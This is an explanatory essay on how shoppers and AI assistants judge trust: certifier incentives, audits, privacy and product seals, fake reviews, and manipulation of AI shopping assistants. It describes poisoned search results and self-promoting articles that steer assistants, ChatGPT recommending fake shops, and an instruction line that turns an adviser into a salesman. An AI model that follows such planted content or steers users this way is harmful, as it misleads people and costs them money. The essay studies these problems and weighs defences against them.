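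Nimase and colleagues used the same model, GPT-4o mini, to write the texts, rank the products and judge the persuasion, which may have made detection easier. Real manipulators would also adapt to avoid detection. Even with the detector set to flag 6% of honest descriptions, the strongest manipulation methods kept most of their gains. A keyword filter that also flagged 6% of honest descriptions caught different manipulations, so a platform could use both. Together, though, they could flag up to 12% of honest descriptions.

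### Checking the source and counting sources

A provenance check looks up who published a page or owns a web address. It could stop many imitation shops by comparing their addresses with the brand's official one, but some brands no longer have one. Futurism describes fake shops that copied Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer that went into administration in January 2026 and no longer has its own website. ChatGPT recommended the fake shops to people looking for the retailer's bags.

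Knowing who published a claim doesn't show that it's true, either. A check on the hot-dog article would have identified Germain as its author, which would have helped if the assistant had then recognized that he was praising himself. Companies also praise themselves in articles, on a large scale. Germain mentions a study in which, for about 44% of questions about the best product of some kind, ChatGPT cited an article by a company that ranked itself first.

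Another defence is for the assistant to require several independent sources before repeating a claim. If each source has a 10% chance of being wrong, three independent ones will all be wrong only 0.1% of the time. If all three copied the same press release, the chance is still 10%. The hot-dog case shows how easily counting sources can mislead. When another journalist, Katie Notopoulos, tried to take the title with her own article, the AI continued to name Germain. He thinks this was probably because other pages now mentioned his claim, including his own BBC article, which said it was false.

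Someone can also create the extra sources deliberately. In one test in *Agent Skill Security*, copies of a malicious entry took an average of 2.8 of the top five search results. Checks to remove copies reduced the average to about 0.3, though a single copy often survived. Separately owned websites that rephrase the same claim would probably be harder to recognise as copies.

A rule that requires several sources can hurt honest small sellers more than the manipulation it prevents. A new workshop may have a good product, one website and no press coverage. In the Ahrefs test, one model never repeated the false claims, but it also never used the brand's own website. An assistant could reduce this harm by accepting a small firm's own statements about its opening hours or the size of a table, while asking for outside evidence that its supplement cures back pain.

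### Lists of verified sellers

An operator could also limit purchases to sellers whose identity someone has checked. For an agent that spends money without asking, this is probably the strongest protection against imitation shops, because a convincing website is no longer enough to get paid. No published test seems to have measured how much fraud this restriction prevents or how many honest sellers it excludes.

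The cost would fall hardest on small firms. If verification costs $200 a year, a shop with 10,000 orders pays two cents per order, while one with 50 orders pays four dollars. Yet smaller brands need the protection most, since Podqi's test found risky links more often in answers about them. An operator could reduce the problem by making verification free below a certain turnover, or by letting the agent suggest unverified sellers but requiring it to ask the user before paying.

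A list can also go out of date when a shop closes and a fraudster buys its web address. The list confirms only who the seller is, so a verified seller can still invent statistics about its products.

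## Who should choose and pay the certifier?

A list of verified sellers is only as reliable as the organisation that verifies them. The firms being examined usually pay that organisation, and they can generally switch to a more lenient one. The best evidence on the effects of this arrangement comes from bond ratings and factory audits, where economists could compare the certifier's verdict with an independent one.

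### What an honest certifier leaves out

A certifier can keep buyers poorly informed without lying. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that learns what sellers know about their products and decides how much to publish. Under fairly broad conditions, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

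Suppose products are worth anything from 0 to 100 to buyers, with every value equally likely, and a few others don't work. The certifier gives the same seal to everything that works. Buyers then assume that a product without a seal is worthless, so every seller of a working product needs one. Buyers will pay 50, the average value, for a sealed product, and the certifier can charge the seller nearly all of it.

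If the certifier published exact values instead, sellers of poor products would refuse to pay for certification. The most profitable fee would then be 25, and only sellers whose products were worth more than 50 would pay it. Averaged over all products, the certifier would earn about 12.50 instead of nearly 50. It therefore prefers to issue the seal, which is always true but uninformative.

Sellers also tend to prefer pass/fail tests. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) finds that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate when sellers decide what information to provide. A planner who cared about the whole market could improve the outcome by raising the pass mark.

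Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they know. But the model assumes that certifiers stick to the disclosure rules they announce. If they can adjust grades, competition can do harm.

### Shopping for a grade

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The borrower, or issuer, usually pays for the rating, and typically only if the agency publishes it. An issuer that dislikes a proposed grade can decline it and try another agency.

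Letting issuers choose which ratings to publish biases the published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency mistakes one bad bond in five for a good one. An issuer with a bad bond has a 20% chance of getting a good rating from one agency. If it can ask three agencies and publish only the best result, the chance rises to 49%, provided the agencies' mistakes are independent. A careful investor would wonder about the two missing ratings, but many investors take the published one at face value.

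*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this shopping alongside agencies that can also inflate a grade to win business, at some risk to their reputation. Two competing agencies often serve the market worse than one, the paper finds, because the issuer has more chances to find a flattering grade. Grade inflation is worst in boom years, when more investors are trusting and few bonds fail.

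Agencies in the model also inflate ratings more for clients that bring them more business. This was a danger in the market for securities built from risky American mortgages, which collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Bolton and colleagues cite a sample examined by the US securities regulator in which 12 firms arranged 80% of the deals.

In 2008, New York's attorney general agreed with the three main credit rating agencies that issuers would pay in advance, whatever the grade. In the model, this removes the reason to inflate grades but still lets issuers hide the ones they don't like. Bolton and colleagues therefore want agencies to publish every rating an issuer requests. They also want someone to oversee the agencies' methods, since an agency that has already collected its fee has less reason to spend money on accuracy.

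### When bond issuers began to pay

Investors used to pay for bond ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

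While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, and the difference disappeared. The rise lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving a typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

A higher rating is not necessarily a worse one, since S&P might have been too strict before 1974. But S&P raised its ratings only where it had more to gain, which Jiang and colleagues measured in the published version by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. This counts against the explanation, because an agency correcting its excessive caution would have had no reason to raise only those ratings. The comparison with Moody's also rules out a general improvement in bond quality.

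PPI, a US think tank, defends having issuers pay for ratings. It argues that this produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and points out that better-rated mortgage securities defaulted less often even in the 2008 crisis. But agencies can rank bonds in the right order and still grade all of them too high. A pension fund that is allowed to buy only top-rated bonds needs the grades to be accurate as well as the order.

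The argument against charging buyers is better. Stahl and Strausz (2017) find that a certifier paid by buyers has a reason to obstruct transparency, because the information it sells would be worth less in a transparent market. They add that buyers can take a missing certificate as a sign that the seller has something to hide only when sellers pay for certification. Charging buyers instead of sellers therefore replaces one conflict of interest with another. An experiment in India tried a different solution, in which the firms being examined no longer controlled the choice of certifier or the fee.

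### Factory audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires a private audit firm, which visits in three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The written rules look strict. Audit teams need a new certificate every two years, a firm can't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and it can lose the right to audit if it files a false report.

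In practice, nobody believed the reports, not even the regulator. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a new auditing scheme in an experiment with 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the factories for the scheme, which ran for two years. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to independently repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.

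In the second year, the scheme also paid auditors more for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the factories that had stayed in the old scheme, without warning their auditors. For soot and other particles from boilers, auditors placed 73% of these factories between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of the factories as over the limit, whereas the back-checks found 59%. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings were false passes.

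The reform cut false passes by about 80%, but some remained. Auditors in the new scheme still reported 39% of factories as just under the particle limit, while back-checks found 14% there.

Audit firms that worked under both schemes at the same time reported more pollution at factories in the reformed one, so the result can't be explained by better auditors joining the new scheme. The honesty of Gujarat's auditors depended heavily on who chose, paid and checked them, whereas honesty was a stable trait among the New York taxi drivers in Tang's study.

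More truthful reports also led to cleaner factories. About six months after the last audits, pollution at factories in the reformed scheme was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Water pollution was 0.30 lower, while the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement came mainly from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, which fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are given less weight, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

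### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the new scheme's parts, because every factory assigned to it got all of them. Doing so would have required groups with random assignment but no back-checks, groups with back-checks but no central payment, and so on, and 473 factories were too few to divide that way.

The parts also depend on one another. If factories can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency will still win an auditor business, and back-checks do little to change that. If nobody checks the readings, a randomly assigned auditor can take a bribe on top of the fee. A randomly assigned auditor will also probably skip laboratory work if the fee doesn't cover it.

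The study gives some clues about the effects of individual parts of the new scheme. The pollution that auditors reported under it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect their pay. This suggests that the bonus had an effect, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so some other change that January could explain the jump. Auditors in the old scheme also reported more accurately after a college had back-checked one of their factories, which suggests that the checks mattered too.

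Inspecting factories more often achieved less. In another part of the project, Duflo and colleagues hired retired officials to raise the number of government inspections from about two a year to four. The regulator cited these factories for more violations, but in the preliminary analysis their pollution didn't fall by a statistically significant amount. The researchers think the threat of punishment was still too remote to deter the factories.

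### How many reports does someone need to check?

The condition that keeps a seller honest also applies to certifiers. The chance of exposure (p) times the resulting loss (L) must be at least the gain from a false pass (g).

Suppose a false pass keeps a client worth 5,000, and exposure would cost the certifier 200,000 in penalties and lost business. Then the chance of exposure, p, has to be at least 5,000 ÷ 200,000, or 2.5%. If a back-check always exposes a false pass, checking one report in forty is enough, as long as the certifier can't predict which one. Back-checks are affordable because nobody has to repeat all the work.

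Back-checks miss some false passes, so a larger share of reports has to be checked. If a back-check exposes a false pass only half the time, that share doubles. Exposure also may not lead to punishment, as with the extra inspections in Gujarat. The table shows both effects.

| Chance that a check exposes a false pass | Reports to check if exposure always brings the full loss | Reports to check if it does so one time in four |
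|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 25% | 100% |
| 2% | Not enough even at 100% | Not enough even at 100% |

A regulator could respond by raising the penalty, which costs less than sending out more inspectors. But a certifier with assets of 50,000 can't lose 200,000, so for that certifier the first figure in the table becomes 10%. Heavy penalties are also unfair when checks can be wrong. If a check catches half of all false passes but also wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, lying raises the risk of punishment by only 40 percentage points per check. The share to check is then 2.5% ÷ 0.4, or 6.25%, and some honest certifiers still lose 200,000.

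Gujarat's scheme handled this better than a single large fine would have. It based pay on the average gap between an auditor's readings and the back-checks, so one unlucky reading did little harm, while habitual under-reporting lowered the fee for every audit. The best and worst rates differed by 17,500 rupees, about $350. A factory threatened with closure could easily have offered a larger bribe, so auditors were probably also afraid of losing the right to audit.

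### A privacy seal

TRUSTe, once the best-known issuer of privacy seals for websites, faced neither a large risk of exposure nor a large loss from it. The sites paid for their own certification. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) reports that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

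In 2004, after complaints from users, TRUSTe investigated a company called Gratis Internet and cleared it. New York's attorney general later found that the company had sold the personal details of 7.2 million people, contrary to its privacy policy.

A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites carry it more often than untrustworthy ones do. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman tested this with data from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically visited websites, signed up with fresh email addresses to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed programs to look for spyware. In a sample of more than 500,000 sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Most sites with the seal were trustworthy, but a visitor who saw it had reason to be slightly more suspicious.

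The seal attracted dubious sites rather than making sites worse, because they had more to gain from looking respectable and could get the seal easily. Edelman suggests that seals like this survive because some users are slow to learn, or never learn, that the seals mean little.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site it certified had to make changes first. Both may be true of a certifier with low standards. A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware, whereas the seal mostly concerned privacy policies, so a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman replies that users take the seal as a sign of general good conduct. He had a possible conflict of interest because he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, though the company's tests were automatic.

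Edelman found that BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, was a weak positive signal. So a seal can carry some information even when websites pay for it.

### Implants nobody tested

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. By the time the fraud came to light in 2010, about 300,000 women in as many as 65 countries had received the company's implants, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). A British report found that PIP's implants ruptured twice as often as other brands.

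PIP's products had a European safety certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) says that the company never tested the implants. It certified PIP's quality management system, as European rules required for this kind of device. PIP gave the auditors complete records showing the approved gel and hid evidence of the other gel.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that TÜV Rheinland took part in the fraud, and a French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison for offences that included deceiving TÜV Rheinland. The weakness was in the check, because inspecting documents that the manufacturer has written exposes carelessness but is unlikely to expose a manufacturer who lies. That kind of check is near the bottom row of the table above, and more frequent visits of the same kind would have made little difference.

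A better check, which required no laboratory, would have been to compare how much gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier with how many implants it made. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence pointed out in 2021 that PIP had bought far too little gel for that number of implants.

Whether a certifier has to look for such things was disputed. The European Court of Justice ruled that a certifier has no general duty to monitor a manufacturer, but must do everything necessary once there are signs that a device may break the rules (Wery 2017, *Dispositif médical non conforme*). The ruling left national courts to decide who was liable (Mezher 2017, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*).

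Courts reached very different decisions on claims against TÜV Rheinland. German courts dismissed them in more than 240 decisions, by the company's count, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected them. The court in Aix ordered the company to pay 3,000 euros each to more than 13,000 women, or at least 39 million euros, and turned down about 6,200 others for lack of evidence. Protard and Lough (2021), in *French court orders damages for victims of PIP breast implant scandal*, report that a Paris appeal court also found the company negligent. Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) describes an award to 605 of 1,319 women in another case.

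The law firm CMS argues in *French PIP/TÜV decision* that certifiers may no longer be able to use a manufacturer's deceit as a defense if a thorough inspection would have uncovered it. That would increase L. But the loss depends on the country and arrives more than ten years later, so it is a poor deterrent for the people planning inspections now.

### Kosher food

Food companies also pay for kosher certification, and it seems to work well. Kosher food is a credence good, since shoppers can't taste whether a biscuit meets Jewish dietary law. In *Kosher* (2013), the law professor Timothy Lytton describes widespread fraud in the American kosher meat trade of the early twentieth century. Private agencies later built a system that observant Jews largely trust, and a few large agencies now dominate it.

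Lytton gives much of the credit to the way the agencies depend on one another. A biscuit may contain flavouring, oil and emulsifier from three suppliers, each with a different agency's seal. The agency that certifies the biscuit relies on the other agencies' work, and if one of them has been careless, the biscuit's seal is false too. So it has reason to find out which agencies are lax and refuse ingredients they certified. Refusal is a serious penalty for a lax agency, because food companies have little use for a seal that other agencies reject.

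In effect, rivals carry out the back-checks and impose the loss at their own expense. It also helps that a core of very observant customers reads labels closely and spreads word of mistakes, and that many people who run the agencies share their customers' religious commitment.

Competition among kosher agencies works because a bad certificate from one damages the others, which gives them a reason to watch each other. Rival bond raters have no comparable reason, since one agency's inflated grade doesn't make another's false. Lytton's evidence is historical, though, and includes nothing like Gujarat's back-checks, which would show how many false passes the kosher system lets through. Much of that system's success may also depend on shared religious commitment that other industries can't copy.

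### A seal for AI advisers

A seal might tell people which AI assistants give honest advice, but an operator can change an assistant much faster than a manufacturer can redesign a kettle. If a certifier tests an assistant once a year and the operator updates it every month, eleven of the twelve versions carry the seal untested. Small updates can matter, as Allouah and colleagues found when one Gemini model's position bias reversed between its preview and its official release. An operator can also change the assistant's instructions without changing the model, and one added line was enough to make a book adviser act like a salesman.

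The certifier could instead approve the operator's procedures for testing each update. That is practical, but PIP had the same kind of certificate. The arrangement would also need some unannounced tests of the assistant people actually use, and the operator would have to keep each certified version available so that a second tester could repeat the work. Otherwise, back-checks should be easier than in Gujarat, where testers had to climb chimneys, because a second tester only has to ask the assistant the same thousand questions.

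A certifier of leading assistants would also have very few customers. Suppose five operators each pay it 1 million dollars a year. Failing one of them puts a fifth of its income at risk. If someone back-checks 20% of its reports and each check has an even chance of exposing a false pass, then p, the chance that a false pass is exposed, is 10%. The certifier would have to lose at least 10 million dollars when caught for the expected loss to outweigh even one year's fee. Few certifiers could pay twice their annual revenue, and a government might hesitate to bankrupt the only certifier it had.

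Many smaller companies build travel, shopping or health assistants on other developers' models, and certifying these assistants would spread the risk over more clients. It might also make certifiers depend on one another to some extent, as kosher agencies do, because whoever certifies a travel assistant would be relying on someone else's judgment of the underlying model.

The hardest part may be deciding what the seal means. Gujarat's limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so two laboratories could compare readings, but trustworthiness has no such unit. Even a precise rule, such as recommending the sponsored flight less than half the time, can leave room for argument. When Maier and colleagues had different language models score the same replies, the results varied widely. An operator that could choose the scoring method could therefore decide whether it passed. If the pass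 mark were low enough for every assistant to meet, the seal would be accurate but wouldn't help users distinguish between assistants, as in Lizzeri's model.

### Whom would people trust to certify AI?

Proposals for AI certification have focused on what kind of organisation should do it. In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch reviewed 16 academic papers on the question. Several propose a government body, including one modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Others propose commercial auditors, non-profit organisations or some combination. A few would let companies declare their own compliance, partly because outsiders may lack the expertise or fall behind the technology.

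Practice was also patchy. ORCAA, a commercial auditor, certified the recruitment-software company HireVue in 2020. Google, IBM and Microsoft published their own principles, but Blösser and Weihrauch cite research that found few concrete actions behind many such declarations.

They then asked 404 people in the United Kingdom how much they would approve of different certifiers, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each participant rated one type of certifier for eight uses of AI, including diagnosing illness from medical images, allocating social housing and setting insurance prices.

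| Certifier | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-profit organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

Government scored significantly higher than commercial certifiers and self-declaration, but not significantly higher than non-profit organisations. The preference for government was clear in health and public safety but disappeared in finance and social benefits. Blösser and Weihrauch chose the UK partly because trust in government is low there, so the preference might be stronger elsewhere. But the study was about AI that makes decisions about people, and users might feel differently about an assistant that only advises them.

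Approval also doesn't measure whether a certifier would do the job well. A government agency doesn't need to please operators to earn its fees, but it may be lenient towards AI that the government uses, and it could be slow or badly informed. A non-profit certifier still has a reason to please operators if they choose and pay it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, co-founded TRUSTe but later told the US Federal Trade Commission that it was time to move away from strict self-regulation.

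The most troubling result is that participants gave about the same approval to the two lowest-rated options, an outside auditor and a company that vouches for itself. If users see so little difference between the two, operators will gain few customers by paying for a strict independent examination and could save the money by awarding themselves a seal.

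## Can reviews and independent product tests remain reliable?

Customer reviews should be harder for sellers to influence than certificates. Sellers usually pay for their own certificates, so a strict laboratory might lose clients, whereas reviews come from many customers whom sellers aren't supposed to choose or pay. But many sellers do pay reviewers, and AI has made fake reviews almost free to write. AI assistants can also answer from other people's reviews and tests without sending readers to the sites that published them, which may leave nobody to pay for new tests.

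### What reviewers and testers can find out

Reviews show what customers experienced, including problems too rare for a laboratory to notice. Suppose one kettle in 100 fails within a year. A laboratory that tests three of them has a 97% chance of seeing no failure, but about 20 of every 2,000 buyers will have a kettle that breaks, and some will complain. A laboratory can check things that customers can't, such as whether a sunscreen blocks as much ultraviolet light as stated on its label. Neither reviews nor laboratory tests can establish whether a patient needed a filling, because that depends on the patient's own tooth.

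Summaries can easily leave out rare but serious problems. *The hidden dangers behind Tripadvisor's AI hotel summaries*, by the British consumer organisation and product tester Which?, argues that the site's AI summaries of hotel reviews gloss over dangerous conditions. It describes a resort whose reviews mentioned food poisoning 102 times. Some of those mentions may concern the same illness, but a traveller would still want to know about them. Tripadvisor rejects the criticism and points out that users can easily click through to the reviews, but a summary is mainly useful to people who don't read them.

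### Fake reviews of hotels and restaurants

Good fake reviews are hard to tell from real ones, so economists often look for places where sellers have more reason to cheat. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared reviews of the same American hotels on two websites. Anyone could post on Tripadvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months.

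A difference between the sites might only mean that they attract different travellers, and a difference between two kinds of hotel might reflect real quality. The researchers therefore checked whether the gap between the sites was larger for hotels with a stronger motive to cheat. Independent hotels with small owners have the strongest motive, because a chain caught cheating at one hotel risks the reputation of its others.

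"Promotional Reviews" (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews on Tripadvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next to such an independent hotel had six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no close neighbour. Both effects are substantial, since the average hotel had 37 five-star reviews and 30 with one or two stars. These estimates are differences between hotels, so the total number of fakes could be higher if the chains cheated too.

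*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) used the restaurant reviews that Yelp's software filtered out, about 16% of the total, as a stand-in for fakes. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones had more suspicious praise, and chains had less. Restaurants facing more competition received more suspicious criticism. Data on businesses that a Yelp sting caught soliciting fake reviews supported these results.

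But the 16% is a poor estimate of the share of reviews that were fake, because the software also hides honest ones. In 2024, Yelp received about 21 million reviews and declined to recommend 18% of them. *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness* (Singhal and Pacheco, 2025) found that the software disproportionately filtered reviews by less established users. If someone joins Yelp to warn others about one terrible meal, few people may see the warning.

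### Buying a "verified" review

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) gives the best view of how the trade works. Research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, and identified about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. The reviewer bought the product, waited several days, posted a five-star review and received a full refund through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, sellers also paid reviewers an average of $6.24 on top of the refund.

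Because the reviewer had bought the product, Amazon labelled the review a "Verified Purchase". The label was therefore almost useless for telling good reviews from bad ones. It appeared on 98% of the reviews that Amazon later deleted from these products and 96% of those that stayed.

Requiring reviewers to buy the product makes fake reviews more expensive, but it can favour the wrong sellers. The table shows He and colleagues' example of two products that each sell for $25, assuming an 8% Amazon commission, sales tax, PayPal fees and no cash payment to the reviewer.

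| | Better product | Cheaper-made product |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to make | $20 | $15 |
| Full cost of one fake review | $24.37 | $19.37 |
| Profit on each extra sale | $3 | $8 |
| Extra sales needed to cover the cost | 8.1 | 2.4 |

The seller of the worse product needs fewer than a third as many extra sales to break even. Attacking a rival costs much more, because the attacker has to buy the rival's product at full price and gains only part of the business the rival loses. Requiring reviewers to buy the product therefore does more to protect sellers from attacks by rivals than to protect buyers from sellers who promote their own products with fake reviews.

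After a seller began recruiting reviewers, the number of reviews per week roughly doubled and average weekly sales rose from about 16 units to 20. Sellers often advertised more and cut prices at the same time, so reviews might not explain the whole increase. Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020 allowed a better test. Seventy-four products had begun buying reviews around then and got little for their money. Compared with those products, the sales rank of the others (where 1 is the best seller) improved by about 31%. He et al. reported 45.5%, but their estimate of −0.375 on a logarithmic scale converts to 31%.

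After sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, their products' share of one-star reviews rose. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when the recruiting began, the share passed 20% within two months. These ratings suggest that sellers were not simply using fake reviews to get good new products noticed, which could have been harmless.

Verified reviews can also mislead even when nobody pays for praise, because a business can choose which customers to invite to write them. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) found that on Trustpilot, a business review site, unverified ratings averaged about one star lower than verified ratings of the same company. Some of that gap may come from fake reviews or from angry customers who prefer to stay anonymous. But if companies mostly invite satisfied customers, an assistant that counts only verified reviews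 will rate those companies too highly, even though every reviewer is a real customer.

### Why a platform may tolerate inflated ratings

Amazon deleted about 43% of the reviews of the products in the study, so it was clearly trying to remove fakes. But half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, while the typical campaign to recruit fake reviewers lasted six days. The products also kept most of their gains in Amazon's search rankings for at least two months after the recruiting stopped.

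Slow detection could explain this, but so could Amazon's commission, which it earns whether or not the buyer is happy. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) models a marketplace with this conflict of interest. Good sellers deliver what they promise, and the buyer and seller gain r each. Bad sellers keep the money and deliver nothing, so the seller gains 1 and the buyer loses 1. Since r is less than 1, a seller earns more from a single dishonest sale than from an honest one.

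The platform labels each seller good or bad, sometimes wrongly. It gives the good label to a share α of good sellers and a share β of bad ones. Buyers know how accurate the labels are, and sellers gradually copy whichever type earns more. If the labels are accurate enough for some sellers to stay good, the share of good sellers settles at (1 − β) ÷ [r(1 − α) + (1 − β)]. Buyers then always buy from sellers labeled good and buy from the others half of the time.

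Suppose r is 0.8, the commission is 0.2 and the platform recognises 90% of good sellers. If it mislabels 20% of bad sellers as good, 91% of sellers are good and 91.8% of visits end in a sale. If it mislabels 60%, the share of good sellers falls to 83%, but sales rise to 92.5% of visits. The platform earns slightly more, while the average buyer's gain drops by 21%, from 0.64 to 0.50.

But once the platform mislabels more than 67.5% of bad sellers, cheating is more profitable than honesty, good sellers disappear and buyers stop buying. This limit falls as the commission rises, because good sellers then have thinner margins and need a bigger advantage from their labels. At a commission of 0.6, the limit is 45%. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin find that a platform free to set its own commission therefore often prefers fairly accurate ratings, though the sellers pay for them.

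The model also predicts that when accuracy is costly, a platform may spend money to make its ratings worse. This is less plausible for a real company than neglect. In the example above, catching many more bad sellers would slightly reduce revenue, so the platform has reason enough not to hire staff to do it. The model's safeguard also depends on buyers knowing how often the labels are wrong. Real shoppers don't know this, so they may keep trusting a platform long after its ratings have become less accurate.

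Platforms could make fake reviews less profitable by taking away the higher search position that businesses gain from them. Tripadvisor does something similar. Its head of safety, Becky Foley, told CNBC that it penalises violators in its rankings for a year and puts a red badge on repeat offenders' listings.

A warning that leaves the score intact is weaker, because an assistant that reads only the score would miss it. Which?'s *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* describes a business that had a Trustpilot alert for misleading behaviour but still scored 4.9 out of 5. Reviewers who had rated nothing else left 91% of its five-star ratings. Trustpilot says it has since removed suspected fakes from the businesses in the investigation.

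### What AI-written reviews change

The average Trustpilot review is 33 words long. At GPT-4o mini's launch price in July 2024, generating 1,000 reviews of that length cost less than ten cents. The Amazon sellers in the table spent about $20 per review, nearly all of it on the product and fees. Cheap text therefore makes a great deal of difference where anyone can post, but little where a reviewer has to buy something first.

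AI also makes fake reviews more varied. A person who writes fifty reviews in an evening will start to repeat phrases, while a model can invent fifty customers with different complaints. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could tell real product reviews from AI-written ones. They were right 50.8% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing. Language models did no better and sometimes did worse.

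People were too suspicious of positive reviews and especially bad at recognising fake negative ones, while the models tended to classify reviews as real. That bias is worrying in an assistant that bases its recommendations on reviews, although newer models may be less prone to it.

Fake negative reviews may already be increasing. Lerman and colleagues studied 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024, focusing on the week before and the week after each of ten dates when OpenAI cut prices or released a model. If businesses use AI to write fake reviews, unverified reviews should change more than verified ones after these dates. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points among unverified reviews relative to verified ones, and the five-star share fell by 0.46 points. These changes appeared after model releases but not after price cuts.

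Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses are using AI to attack competitors. This makes economic sense because an unverified attack doesn't require buying the rival's product. But the old model could already write a convincing complaint, so it is odd that businesses would respond within days to a slightly better one. The reviews also didn't become longer or more alike, and their total number didn't clearly change. Genuine customers may have used the new models to write complaints they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to write. One of the ten dates was 18 December 2024, when late Christmas deliveries might also have annoyed customers.

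Platforms report large numbers of AI-written reviews, but these figures include only the reviews they caught. Tripadvisor (2025) removed 214,000 in 2024, and Yelp filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected ones in 2025. Many of them were probably honest. Foley says that most AI-written reviews on Tripadvisor come from ordinary travellers who want to polish their writing, and that the company removes them to avoid "a sea of sameness". Staff incentives were a bigger problem than AI-written reviews on Tripadvisor, which removed 360,000 reviews linked to schemes that rewarded hotel and restaurant staff for positive reviews.

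Total removals are just as hard to interpret. TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI* reports that Trustpilot removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024, 90% of them automatically. BriefGlance's *Trustpilot Expands AI-Driven Review Tools to Boost Brand Visibility* puts the 2025 figure at 7.8 million. The increase could mean that fakes became more common or that Trustpilot got better at finding them.

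If platforms can no longer identify fake reviews from the text, they have to look at who posted them. The Nautilus interview *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews* describes a detector that does this. Sellers who buy fake reviews have to get them from a fairly small group of people, so their products share an unusual number of reviewers. The detector finds these clusters with high accuracy. This should work best where reviewers need a real purchase and an account with some history. On an open site, someone can create a new account for every fake, which may be one reason Yelp closed more than a million accounts in 2025, up 138% from the year before.

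### What the law now forbids

Fake reviews were already illegal in the United States as a form of deception, and in 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against a weight-loss supplement company that had paid for fake reviews on Amazon. The FTC's rule on consumer reviews, which took effect in October 2024, made the prohibitions explicit and allowed fines of more than $50,000 per violation. Businesses may not buy or sell fake reviews, including AI-written ones attributed to people who don't exist, or pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. They also may not run a supposedly independent site that reviews their own products, as the trampoline sellers did.

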